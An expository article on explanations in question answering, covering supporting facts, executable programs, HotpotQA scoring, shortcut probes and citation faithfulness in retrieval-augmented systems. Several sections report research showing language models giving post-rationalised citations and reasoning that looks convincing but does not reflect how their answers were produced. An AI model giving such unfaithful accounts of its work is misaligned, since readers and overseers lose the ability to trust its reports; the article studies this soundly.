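# Knowledge-based and operational explanations for question answering: supporting facts, inference chains and executable programs

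## Two kinds of explanation for an answer

Question answering is the field of computer science that develops programs to answer questions asked in ordinary language. The answer may come from a text supplied with the question (a task called reading comprehension), from a database, or from what the program learned in training. Most current systems are built on a language model, a neural network trained to predict text, which generates an answer piece by piece from patterns stored in its numerical weights. Many also use retrieval, in which a search component fetches passages that look relevant and adds them to the model's input, so that the model can use documents that were not in its training data.

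Some questions, such as "When was the wrestler Bill Watts born?", need only one fact. A multi-hop question needs two or more facts in combination. To answer "When was Erik Watts's father born?", a reader must first identify the father, Bill Watts, and then look up his date of birth. Bill Watts is the bridge entity, which links the two facts but isn't named in the question.

An answer alone, such as a date, gives a reader nothing to check, so many systems return an explanation with it. *A Survey on Explainability in Machine Reading Comprehension* (Thayaparan, Valentino and Freitas, 2020) sorted the explanations then in use into two kinds. A knowledge-based explanation shows part of the background knowledge that connects the question to the answer, as supporting facts, inference rules or both. An operational explanation is a symbolic program, built from atomic operations, that leads to the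 answer when executed.

### One question explained both ways

Thayaparan and colleagues take the Watts question from HotpotQA, a collection of multi-hop questions. The answer is May 5, 1939, and the knowledge-based explanation consists of two supporting sentences. In substance:

1. Erik Watts is the son of Bill Watts, a member of the Hall of Fame of the wrestling company WWE.
2. William F. Watts Jr., born May 5, 1939, is an American former wrestler and promoter who entered the WWE Hall of Fame in 2009.

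A reader who trusts both sentences will accept the date, but only by making two inferences that neither sentence states. The first sentence has "son" where the question has "father", so the reader must reverse the relation. The first sentence also has "Bill Watts" where the second has "William F. Watts Jr.", so the reader must infer that these are the same man from the surname, the usual short form of William and the Hall of Fame. A fuller explanation would state that if X is the son of a man Y, then Y is X's father, and that the two names belong to one person. The survey's definition allows such rules, but HotpotQA's annotated explanations are passages only and leave much of the inference to the reader.

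The operational explanation of the same answer is a program of two steps, shown here with the value that each step returns:

```
father = find_father("Erik Watts")    # Bill Watts
answer = birth_date(father)           # May 5, 1939
```

Each line calls a primitive, an operation the system can carry out without breaking it down further. Turning a question into a sequence of these operations is called question decomposition. The program shows the order of the steps and an intermediate result. If the date is wrong, a reader can see whether the system identified the wrong man or found the wrong birthday for the right man. The same program can answer a different question if the name in the first line is changed.

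The program gives no evidence, so a reader who doubts that Bill Watts is the father has no sentence to check unless the primitive also returns the passage it used. Some systems provide both kinds of explanation. One by Jiang and Bansal, which Thayaparan and colleagues describe, assembles a network from four small modules (find, relocate, compare and one that does nothing) and outputs supporting facts along with the sequence of operations.

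### What a reader may be asking

Suppose a system answers "May 5, 1939" and someone asks why. There are at least three things the person may want to know.

- **Why is the answer true?** This is a question about the Watts family. The two sentences answer it, and they would answer it just as well if no machine had ever seen the question.
- **How did the system compute the answer?** This is about the steps that turned the question into a date. If the system ran the two-line program, the program and its intermediate value are the reply.
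- **How did the model come to give it?** This is about the neural network: what in its input and its weights led it to produce this date or, if it wrote a program, this program.

When a model writes a program and an interpreter runs it, anyone can inspect and repeat the computation that produces the answer, but this doesn't explain why the model chose that program. If the model instead reads passages and outputs a date directly, all the computation happens inside the network, and there is no separate program to inspect.

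A reply that shows an answer is true may not describe how the model reached it. Suppose the retrieved passages contain exactly one date of birth. A model might return it because the question has the words "when" and "born", without ever connecting Erik to Bill. The two sentences would show that the answer is true, but they would be a false account of what the model did. This could happen in practice. Thayaparan and colleagues cite several studies in which questions from multi-hop collections needed no multi-hop reasoning or could be answered using statistical shortcuts.

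An older philosophical definition helps to distinguish the two kinds of explanation. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of more than 250 social science publications on explanation, quotes the philosopher David Lewis, who held that to explain an event is "to provide some information about its causal history". The model's output is an event whose causal history includes the input and the weights. The birth of Bill Watts is part of that history only through text that the model processed.

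The words "why" and "how" do not reliably distinguish the two kinds of explanation. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) separates understanding why an answer is correct from insight into how a system obtained it. But in the systems that the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* describes, which prove their answers in formal logic, the reply to "how" is largely an account of why the answer follows. When a user types "how" after an answer, the system displays the rule from which it deduced the answer. The user can then ask "how" about each condition of that rule, down to the facts that someone entered directly. The textbook adds that the user need not know anything about the proof procedure or the actual computation.

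### A tension in the survey's definition

Thayaparan and colleagues write that an explanation answers a question beginning "How did the model arrive at the conclusion", and that it does so by exposing the internal reasoning that links problem to conclusion. But their definition of a knowledge-based explanation mentions only the problem, the conclusion and the knowledge that connects them, not the model. Facts can connect a question to its answer even if the model did not use them.

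The methods under review have the same gap as the wording. In some of the systems, one module picks the facts and a different module picks the answer. Some researchers find human annotation too expensive and construct training explanations from known answers instead. For a single-hop question, they take the sentence that contains the answer. For a multi-hop question, they build a path from the question to that sentence, and one group kept the shortest path with the most words in common. An explanation built this way may be useful, but it does not record how a model reached the answer.

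Human-written reference explanations have a similar status. Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, reviewed 65 datasets of textual explanations and describe their contents as human justifications for the true label. The annotators wrote before the model had seen the question, so they were explaining the answer rather than the model. *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* (2021) goes further and argues that evidence alone does not meet any definition of explanation in the psychology literature, because it does not show how the evidence leads to the label. The Watts sentences are a mild case because readers can easily supply the missing steps.

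A charitable reading of the survey takes into account its stated aim of designing models that are interpretable from the start. If a system can answer only from the facts it displays, those facts are part of how it reached its answer. Whether a given system works that way has to be tested. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn that claims of inherent interpretability should be verified before anyone trusts them. Their example is attention, the weights a network uses to combine parts of its input. Researchers had treated these weights as a ready-made explanation until later experiments cast doubt on this.

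Operational explanations fit the survey's definition better because running the program produces the answer. However, the survey cites a finding by Subramanian and colleagues that some modules in networks of this type do not perform their intended operation.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what produced the answer, and plausibility is the degree to which it convinces a human reader. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) stresses that an explanation can be convincing even if it is unfaithful or the model was wrong.

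Either property can occur without the other. If a system wrongly gave Erik's own birthday and displayed the sentence it had copied the date from, the explanation would be faithful but the answer false. The reverse case worries Jacovi and Goldberg more. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation unrelated to how the model made the prediction. The judge mistakes the explanation for the model's reasoning and acts on it.

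They also show why a helpful explanation need not be faithful. If a system highlighted random content words whenever its answer was right and random punctuation marks whenever its answer was wrong, users would soon make better decisions with it, because the nicer-looking highlights would accompany the correct answers. But the highlights would always misrepresent what the model relied on.

According to Jacovi and Goldberg, people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Comparing an explanation with human-written references also measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. Supporting facts are usually scored this way, by their overlap with the sentences that annotators chose. A high score is good evidence that a system finds relevant text, but it does not show whether the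 system used that text.

An explanation simplifies the process it describes, so it will always fail to match that process on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose asking how faithful an explanation is, for which model and on which inputs, rather than whether it is faithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, calls faithfulness an open validation problem because researchers can only assess it through proxies, and different proxies may capture different aspects of it.

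A common proxy is to delete the material an explanation cites and see whether the answer changes. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) object in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a language model may ignore its input and answer from stored knowledge. A model that has stored the date will still give it after both Watts sentences are deleted. The unchanged answer might mean that the model never used the sentences, or that it used them while they were there and relied on stored knowledge once they were gone.

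Herrewijnen and colleagues consider language models' explanations of their own answers highly plausible but questionably faithful. That judgement is about right, but it doesn't mean the explanations are never faithful. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other models tried to predict a model's behaviour with and without its explanations. The explanations improved predictions for every model tested, and in the best cases they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions.

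### Extractive and abstractive questions

Some questions need a fuller knowledge-based explanation than others. Thayaparan and colleagues call a question extractive if the reasoning it needs is visible in its wording. The Watts question includes the relation (father) and the attribute (date of birth), so the explanation only has to supply the specific facts. An abstractive question requires general knowledge that its wording does not contain.

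In their abstractive example, from the science-exam collection WorldTree, the task is to identify an example of a force producing heat. The answer is two sticks getting warm when rubbed together. The explanation consists of five facts: a stick is a kind of object, rubbing together means moving against, friction is a kind of force, friction occurs when the surfaces of two objects move against each other, and friction raises an object's temperature. Friction appears in neither the question nor the answer. The first two facts restate the answer in terms of objects in general, so that the facts about friction apply to it.

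An operational explanation of this answer could list the forces, keep those that produce heat, and choose the option that shows one of them at work. But almost everything worth explaining is in the test for whether a force produces heat, which these steps leave unexplained. A program shows the structure of a question well, but it explains the science only if its steps include that science.

In 2020, the field had far more knowledge-based benchmarks than operational ones. The survey included a dataset if it had labelled explanations for training or supported the quantitative evaluation of explanations. Of the 17 that qualified, 15 were knowledge-based, and the two operational ones, Break and R3, both dated from 2020. Four of the 17 posed extractive questions, and the other 13, including Break and R3, posed abstractive ones. Most of the systems in the survey were also knowledge-based, which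 it attributes to the lack of large operational datasets until that year. The benchmark count therefore reflects the training data people had collected, and is weak evidence of which kind of explanation is better.

### The same distinction in expert systems

Researchers ran into a version of this problem in the 1970s with expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules. One of the best known, MYCIN, advised physicians on infections. Its explanations began as a debugging aid, a command Edward Shortliffe had added to display the current rule in the programming language Lisp. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* recounts that his research group realised the same rule in English would partly justify the program's question to a physician.

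*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes the facility that grew from this. MYCIN kept a tree of its goals and recorded which rules it had tried for each goal and whether they had succeeded. When it asked whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital, the physician could type WHY. MYCIN then printed its current goal (to determine the category of the organism), the conditions it had already established, and the rule that the missing answer would complete. A second WHY moved up the tree to the next goal, and HOW moved down it. When the physician typed HOW about the result of a gram stain, a laboratory test, MYCIN printed "You said so" and the number of the question the physician had answered.

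Such a trace can hardly misreport which rules ran, because the program generates it from its own rules and record. This is an advantage over supporting facts. But the trace can leave out why a rule exists, as Clancey discovered when he tried to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules (*Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*). One rule forbids the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight because the drug settles in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. MYCIN could cite the rule but not this reason, which nobody had entered because the program worked without it.

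Clancey found that many physicians also could not say why the rules they followed were correct. He noted that they use causal arguments to "prove" a diagnosis after they have reached it. A person's justification for a conclusion can therefore also differ from the reasoning that led to it.

Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, set out to recover the missing reasons. He tested his approach on a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. The old version could report that it set a reduction factor of 0.75 if the patient's blood calcium was above 10, but not why calcium mattered. Swartout compares it to a cook who can bake a good cake without knowing why the recipe calls for baking powder. In informal trials in 1979, medical students and fellows asked for this kind of reason, such as why the program would temporarily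 reduce a dose.

Swartout's system, XPLAIN, did not try to read the reasons off the finished code. It wrote the code itself and kept a record of how. The process ran as follows:

1. People supplied a domain model, a set of causal facts. High calcium, low potassium and digitalis all increase the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over its pacing, which can end in ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of the heartbeat.
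2. They also supplied domain principles, which are general methods with a rationale attached. One of them covers any finding that causes a dangerous change which the drug causes too: if the patient has the finding, lower the dose.
3. An automatic programmer matched the principle against the model, found high calcium and low potassium, and wrote a check for each.
4. It stored each check in a tree beneath the goal that the check served, and went on refining until it reached built-in operations.

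When a user then asked why the program needed the potassium level, XPLAIN found the principle behind that step and printed the causal explanation that low potassium and digitalis both increase the same danger to the heart, so the dose must be reduced. The old program had answered the same question about calcium by saying that it was checking sensitivity due to calcium, because checking sensitivities was a step in beginning therapy.

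Southwick (1991), in *Explaining reasoning*, illustrates the contrast with a program that diagnoses a clogged fuel filter as the cause of a car's breakdown. A trace lists the driver's report of a spluttering engine and the rule linking spluttering to the filter. A deep explanation is that a clogged filter keeps petrol from reaching the carburettor, which is the kind of explanation XPLAIN was meant to produce. Southwick adds strategic explanation, which gives the reason for checking the fuel system first.

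None of this exactly matches the survey's two headings. A MYCIN trace belongs partly under each, because the rules it cites are knowledge and the list of rules that ran is a record of execution. XPLAIN came closer to joining the two properly, because the same knowledge produced a step and justified it, but the justification was still only as good as the causal model people had entered. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, came to regard such justifications as design rationales, which record why someone built a model in a certain way, and no longer as objective documentation of why a rule is correct.

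When a language model writes the two-line Watts program, it produces nothing like XPLAIN's tree. Anyone can run the program and follow its steps, but no stored principle explains why the model wrote those two steps.

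## Supporting facts and cited passages

A supporting fact is a sentence, passage or table cell that a system offers as evidence for its answer. In reading comprehension research, it is usually a highlighted sentence. Users of chatbots and AI search engines know it as a citation, the small numbered link after a claim.

Evidence of this kind can be relevant, sufficient or used, and it can have any of these properties without the others. It is relevant if it concerns what the question is about. It is sufficient if a reader who accepted it would have good reason to accept the answer. The system used it if the answer depended on it. If the question is when Erik Watts's father was born, a sentence giving Erik's birthday is relevant but not sufficient. The two sentences about Erik and Bill Watts are sufficient, but a model that had memorised the date in training could display them without using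 them.

Anyone can judge whether the evidence is relevant and sufficient by reading it alongside the question and the answer. Reading alone can't show whether the system used that evidence to reach its answer, which is a question of faithfulness.

### How HotpotQA collects and scores supporting facts

Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) built *HOTPOTQA*, the collection that contains the Watts question, because earlier collections recorded only the right answer, not the facts that led to it. They treated hyperlinks in the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles as signs that two subjects were related, and sampled pairs of linked paragraphs. Paid online workers then wrote a question that needed both paragraphs, gave the answer, and marked the sentences that determined it. The linked page usually served as the bridge entity. Yang and colleagues chose these pages from a hand-picked set because workers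 struggled to write good questions about some topics, such as the internet protocol IPv4.

Other workers wrote questions comparing two similar things, such as whether the bands Iron Maiden and AC/DC come from the same country. Answering this yes-or-no question requires both bands' articles, whereas the Iron Maiden article alone would be enough to answer which of the two is from the UK. The finished collection has 112,779 questions.

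One question concerns a member of the band Mother Love Bone who died shortly before its album *Apple* was due out, and asks which band he had belonged to earlier. The answer is Malfunkshun, and the worker marked five of the eight sentences in the two paragraphs. In substance, they are:

1. *Return to Olympus* is the only album by the rock band Malfunkshun.
2. It came out after the band had split up and its lead singer, Andrew Wood, had died.
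3. Mother Love Bone was a rock band from Seattle. (Sentence 4 in the original numbering.)
4. Andrew Wood was its frontman. (Sentence 6.)
5. Wood died days before the planned release of *Apple*. (Sentence 7.)

Most later work uses a version of the test in which a system receives the two paragraphs that the worker saw, called the gold paragraphs, shuffled with eight distractors. The distractors are other Wikipedia paragraphs that share wording with the question. The system must return the answer and the supporting sentences.

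Scoring compares the system's sentences with the worker's. Suppose the worker marked the first sentence of paragraph A and the third of paragraph B, or {A1, B3}, and the system returns {A1, B3, B4}. Precision is the share of the system's choices that the worker also marked, here 2/3. Recall is the share of the worker's sentences that the system found, here 2/2, or 1. The F1 score combines the two:

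F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × (2/3) × 1 / (2/3 + 1) = 0.8

Exact match is stricter. It is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 otherwise, so here it is 0.

A joint score covers both the answer and the evidence. It multiplies their precisions, multiplies their recalls, and computes F1 from the two products. If the system above answers "band Malfunkshun" where the reference is "Malfunkshun", half of its words are right and none are missing, so answer precision is 1/2 and answer recall is 1. Joint precision is then 1/3, joint recall is 1, and joint F1 is 0.5.

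These scores measure overlap with the sentences one worker chose, so a set that can't establish the answer may outscore one that can. Suppose a system returns four of the five Malfunkshun sentences and omits the first, which is the only one that names Malfunkshun. The remaining four can't establish the answer, but they have a precision of 1 and a recall of 4/5, for an F1 of 0.89. The set {A1, B3, B4}, which contains everything needed plus one spare sentence, has an F1 of only 0.8.

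The workers also agreed less about supporting facts than about answers, which Yang and colleagues suggest may be because choosing the facts is more subjective. The researchers had at least three further workers annotate each of 1,000 questions and compared the original annotation with whichever new one matched it best. The answer and supporting sentences both matched exactly in only 52.3% of cases, though the joint F1 was 82.6.

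Yang and colleagues' model had one component that estimated the probability that each sentence was a supporting fact and another that located the answer. Training the two together raised answer F1 slightly, from 56.2 to 58.3. The model was not restricted to answering from the sentences the first component picked, so even when that component picked the right ones, the answer might not have been based on them.

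### Right answers without connecting the facts

Many HotpotQA questions can be answered from one paragraph, although they were meant to require two. In *Do Multi-hop Readers Dream of Reasoning Chains?*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2019) trained and tested BERT, a widely used language model of the time, once with only the gold paragraph that contains the answer and once with both gold paragraphs. Adding the second paragraph raised its answer F1 from 77.9 to 79.2. They also cite Min and colleagues' finding that people can answer about 80% of the questions without both paragraphs. For example, a question that begins "which sports team" is easy if the text mentions only one team.

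The second paragraph held useful information that the existing models made little use of. When Wang and colleagues added a component that compared the two paragraphs and the question directly, F1 reached 80.8.

Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Is Multihop QA in DIRE Condition?*, set out to measure how much of any given model's score depends on such shortcuts. Their example asks which country became independent when the Cold War started. One gold paragraph dates the start of the Cold War to 1947, and the other dates India's independence to the same year. If India is the only country in the ten paragraphs with a date of independence, a model can answer "India" without finding out when the Cold War began. Trivedi and colleagues call this disconnected reasoning, or DiRe. Their probe works as follows:

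1. Take a question with its two gold paragraphs, A and B, and its eight distractors.
2. Make two copies of the paragraphs. Remove A from one copy and B from the other, and leave the distractors in both.
3. Run the model on each copy separately, so that it never sees A and B together.
4. Combine the two results mechanically: keep the answer in which the model had more confidence, and pool the supporting facts from both runs.
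5. Score the combined result in the usual way, but give each question no more credit than the model earned on it with all ten paragraphs.

The result is the part of the model's score that it can reach without connecting A to B. Trivedi and colleagues attribute the rest to reasoning over both facts. XLNet, then a recent large language model, had an answer F1 of 71.9, and the rest was only 17.5 points, so disconnected reasoning accounted for about three quarters of its score. The rest was about as large for the much simpler model from the original HotpotQA paper. On a measure that combines the answer with the choice of paragraphs, XLNet was 14 points ahead of the simpler model, but subtracting what each model could score by disconnected reasoning reduced that lead to 3 points. On these figures, most of the apparent progress on HotpotQA between 2018 and 2020 came from models getting better at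 shortcuts.

Trivedi and colleagues also trained XLNet on the split copies to test how well a strong model could do without ever being given both gold paragraphs together. Its pooled selections from these copies reached an F1 of 91.2 for paragraphs and 75.7 for sentences. A system could therefore score well on identifying supporting facts by finding each one separately.

In a follow-up, *Counterfactual Multihop QA*, Guo, Gong and Lai (2022) applied the probe to four models, including BERT and another XLNet. On the split copies, each model kept between 62% and 66% of its ordinary answer F1. Their training method, designed to discourage shortcuts, lowered BERT's probe score for supporting sentences from 64.1 to 54.6 with almost no loss on the ordinary test. BERT's probe score for answers fell only from 47.5 to 45.5.

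The probe passed a good sanity check, in which a version of XLNet that could read only one paragraph at a time scored nearly the same on the split copies as on the full test, as expected. But the probe measures what a model can do with half the evidence, and Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that a model may behave differently when it has all the evidence. The remaining 17.5 points don't prove good reasoning either, because disconnected reasoning is only one kind of bad reasoning.

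A further problem is background knowledge. The probe penalises a model that already knows when the Cold War began, even if the model correctly connects that date to the paragraph about India. This was a modest problem in 2020 and is a much bigger one for current language models, which have absorbed a great deal of Wikipedia. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?*, report answer F1 scores of about 79 to 80 on HotpotQA for GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The 2020 breakdown can't be carried over to those scores, and the scores alone don't reveal how much the models connect. (Whether a model identifies the bridge entity internally is a separate question, which requires looking inside the network.)

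Trivedi and colleagues also proposed a remedy that directly tests whether a model can recognize sufficient evidence. They add copies of each question with a gold paragraph missing, and the model must label every copy as having enough evidence or not. It gets credit for the answer only if all the labels are right. A model that picks out India because it is the only country with a date is unlikely to detect that the Cold War paragraph is missing. With this change, the answer F1 that XLNet could reach by disconnected reasoning, after training for it, fell from 59.8 to 40.7. The test also treats background knowledge more fairly, because a model that connects information has an advantage in judging whether the evidence is complete.

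### Facts smaller than a sentence

Even a correctly chosen sentence can be too coarse an explanation. The first Malfunkshun sentence states both that *Return to Olympus* is an album by Malfunkshun and that Malfunkshun is a rock band. Inoue, Stenetorp and Inui (2019) point out in *R4C* that only the second fact matters to the reasoning. Highlighting the whole sentence doesn't show which fact the system used.

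They therefore asked workers to write derivations, which are sets of short statements that each link two things by a relation. For this question the statements include "Andrew Wood – is lead singer of – Malfunkshun" and "Andrew Wood – is a member of – Mother Love Bone". Neither relation appears in the text in those words, so the worker had to spell out what a reader would normally infer. Only 45 of 256 applicants passed the qualification test. The collection covers 4,588 HotpotQA questions with three derivations each.

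Inoue and colleagues then tested whether the derivations were sufficient to answer the questions, which HotpotQA's scores do not measure. They showed other workers only the question and the derivation, without the paragraphs, and asked whether they could answer the question. For 95.2% of the derivations, most workers said yes. Two experts also checked 50 statements against their source sentences, and both accepted 48.

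To score a system's derivation, a program pairs its statements with those of a reference derivation and gives each pair a similarity between 0 and 1, based on how many characters differ. If a system's three statements score 0.1, 1.0 and 0.8 against a reference with five, precision is 1.9/3, or 0.63, and recall is 1.9/5, or 0.38. The program compares each derivation with three references and keeps only the best match. Because it compares characters, it marks down "is located in" against "is in", even though they mean the same thing. Derivations written by qualified workers scored an F1 of only 69.0 against one reference and 75.6 against three, so even a good explanation can score well below 100.

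A later collection, 2WikiMultiHopQA, uses similar three-part statements with a more fixed vocabulary of relations. In *Analyzing the Effectiveness of the Underlying Reasoning Tasks in Multi-hop Question Answering*, Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) used both collections to test whether learning to produce such statements improves a model's answers. They trained one model to predict supporting sentences, three-part statements and answers together. This raised answer F1 over training on answers alone, from 77.9 to 79.4 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and from 66.4 to 69.4 on the smaller HotpotQA set.

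The model also relied less on sentence position as a shortcut. Supporting facts in these collections tend to be the first sentence of a paragraph. When Ho and colleagues inserted extra sentences to disrupt this pattern, the model's exact-match accuracy fell by 8.9% in one comparison, while the accuracy of the model trained only on answers fell by 13.4%.

But the model did not become better at answering parts of the original questions, such as who the father of Joan of Valois was. In Ho and colleagues' analysis, getting the statements right contributed to finding the correct answer in only 37.5% of cases. This is a problem for Inoue and colleagues' view that derivations let researchers evaluate a system's internal reasoning. A derivation explains why the answer is true better than a highlighted sentence does, but it is still an output, and a model can learn to write "X – father – Y" without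 using that statement when asked for X's father. Later collections add the order of the steps, for example by arranging facts into entailment trees, in which each intermediate conclusion follows from the statements beneath it.

### Correct citations and faithful citations

A chatbot with retrieval usually receives several passages and writes an answer that cites a passage for each claim. The language model generates these citations as it does the rest of its text, by predicting what comes next. A database, by contrast, can keep an exact record, known as provenance, of which items a result came from.

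Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, distinguish correct citations from faithful ones. (RAG, short for retrieval-augmented generation, is the usual name for answering with retrieval.) A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement. To be faithful, it must meet three conditions:

- the document is among those the model retrieved;
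- the document supports the statement;
- the document had a causal effect on the statement.

On this definition, every faithful citation is also correct. Faithfulness in the usual sense corresponds to the third condition alone.

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Germany and given two documents. The first states that Berlin is the capital, and the second praises Berlin's nightlife. The model answers "Berlin". If it took the answer from the first document and cites it, the citation is correct and faithful. If it generated the answer from its parameters and then looked for a document that agreed, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalisation, it would cite the same document, and the citation would be correct but unfaithful. The model might also cite the second document merely because it contains the word "Berlin", and that citation would be neither correct nor faithful.

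The first two cases look identical to a user. This hardly matters for a question about Germany's capital, since the first document gives the answer either way. Wallat and colleagues are more concerned with medicine and law, where documents are complex and a reader may be unable to tell whether a passage supports a claim. In those fields, a reader may take the citation as a sign that the model worked from the document.

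Some systems write the answer without citations and then search for documents to attach to it, which guarantees post-rationalisation. Such citations can be accurate and useful, but they can't show where the answer came from. A model that sees the documents first and writes the answer and citation markers together might cite faithfully, but this has to be tested.

### The planting probe

Adding a few stray words to a document that had no influence on an answer should not cause a model to cite it. Wallat and colleagues tested this by taking short phrases from a model's cited answers, appending them to other documents, and asking the model the same question again. The model, Command R+, has 104 billion parameters and was designed for answering with citations. With the phrases added, it cited 12% of random documents, 57% of documents it had previously identified as relevant but not cited, and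 55% of those it had cited for something else.

Those rates have no baseline. A document that the model had cited once already might well turn up again without any planting. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a control, on the much smaller open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and ends each sentence with exactly one citation.
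2. A program takes four consecutive words from one of these sentences, choosing the four with the most characters, and appends them to a retrieved passage that the answer did not cite.
3. The model answers again from the altered passages. The passage it cited the first time is still there, unchanged.
4. The program finds the sentence in the new answer that best matches the old one and checks whether its citation has moved to the altered passage.
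5. For the control, the model runs on the same passages without the planted words. Any citations of the passage in question are subtracted from the result.

In one case, the model named Heath Ledger as the actor who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about him. After the program added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon.

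For passages that the first answer had not cited, the control rate must be zero, because removing the four words restores the original input exactly and the model's settings make it produce the same output from the same input. The control was essential for passages that the answer had cited elsewhere. The model cited these somewhere in its new answer in 79% to 90% of cases with planting and in 100% without it, so the high rates with planting don't show that planting caused the citations.

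For the main, uncited version of the test, the table gives the percentage of cited sentences whose citation moved to the altered passage. The first three question sets draw on Wikipedia, and RAGTruth draws on other web text.

| Question set | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
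| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

The last three columns show search agents that other researchers had trained from the base model by reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model when its final answer matched a reference. This training did not make citations harder to move. The only statistically significant difference was on RAGTruth, where R-Search did 3 points worse than the base model. Khan and Bhuyan estimate that they would probably have detected a change of about 7 points, so a small improvement remains possible. The result makes sense because none of the three agents was rewarded for pointing to the right passage, although R-Search was also rewarded for steps in its search.

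Khan and Bhuyan's experiment doesn't fully support their conclusion that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful on the Wikipedia-based questions. A moved citation shows that the model's choice of source is sensitive to surface wording. The model had already named Ledger before anyone changed the cartoon summary, so the second citation is a poor guide to where the answer came from. But this doesn't show that the model didn't use the Ledger article the first time. It may have found the name there, written the sentence, and then chosen a citation marker by matching words. In that case the first citation was faithful, although the process that chose it was fragile.

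The rate of moved citations can also understate how often citations are unfaithful. A model might answer from memory and then choose a source by its meaning, regardless of stray words. Its citations would never move, even though all of them would be post-rationalised. The rate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on how often citations are unfaithful in ordinary use.

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the model may also have cited the altered passage because it was following, though poorly, the instruction to answer from the passages. After the planting, that passage does contain some of the words in the claim. They did not check by hand how many cases fit this explanation.

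A more direct test of whether a model used the cited passage would change what the passage states. Wallat and colleagues give responding to such a change as another necessary condition for faithfulness, though they did not test it. If someone edits the Ledger article to name a different actor, a model that relies on the article should change its answer or use other evidence. If the model still names Ledger and cites the edited article, the citation is wrong.

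The figures also come from one 7-billion-parameter model and its descendants, with one prompt and five fixed passages. Fixing the passages made the comparison fair, but it kept the agents from searching as they had been trained to do. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, possibly because it would normally have searched again. The much higher rates for Command R+ aren't evidence that larger models are worse, since Wallat and colleagues used different phrases and a different way of counting. Neither experiment measured how often citations move in current commercial systems.

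### Search agents whose reasoning departs from what they retrieved

A search agent writes out its reasoning between searches, which gives a reader more to inspect than a citation marker does. In *Beyond Correctness*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025) checked whether each search follows from the reasoning before it, whether the reasoning after a search takes account of the results, and whether the final answer follows from the last piece of reasoning.

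The agents' reasoning often failed to reflect the information they had retrieved. On HotpotQA, a second language model acting as judge rated the reasoning as properly reflecting that information in 56.4% of cases for Search-R1 and 58.6% for ReSearch, the best of the agents tested. Higher accuracy did not guarantee better use of the retrieved information. On Natural Questions, one variant of Search-R1 had the highest accuracy of six agents, with 48.8% of answers exactly right, but the judge accepted its use of the retrieved information in only 24.1% of cases. Its last piece of reasoning contained the answer just 3.2% of the time, so reading the reasoning would usually not show a user where the answer came from.

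Rewarding these links helped, unlike rewarding correct answers alone. Xu and colleagues trained an agent with both kinds of reward. Compared with a comparable Search-R1, they report gains of about 14% in how well its reasoning reflected the search results and 7.7% in how well its answers followed from its reasoning. Its answers also became more accurate. Liu and colleagues based similar rewards on HotpotQA's annotations. Their model had to list its supporting documents before reasoning, and it earned full reward for listing exactly the gold documents, half for a partial match and none for a complete miss. A judge also checked whether the reasoning stayed within the listed documents and whether those documents supported it. On HotpotQA, the share of the 7-billion-parameter model's outputs that the judge accepted as consistent rose from 83.3% to 96.3%, and exact-match accuracy rose from 56.5%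 to 64.1%.

Both papers call their measure faithfulness, but each has a judge compare pieces of text. Consistent text is easier to check, and a model whose reasoning contradicts its sources has clearly made an error. However, a model could give a perfectly consistent account of documents that did not affect its answer.

### How often cited pages support the claims

Most users more urgently need to know whether the linked page supports the claim at all. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models as deep research agents, which run many searches and write a long report with citations. Using 130 research questions, they checked whether each link worked, whether the page was on topic, and whether it supported the specific claim.

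For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% of the pages were on topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest share of supported claims and GPT-5 Mini the lowest, with GPT-5.4 at 48%. Many cited pages were therefore relevant but not sufficient to support the claim, which readers can easily miss because a quick look at the link will usually reassure them.

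When Onweller and colleagues raised the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4. Scores for links and topics stayed above 92%. The researchers suspect that the models mix up which fact came from which page as material accumulates. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it directly.

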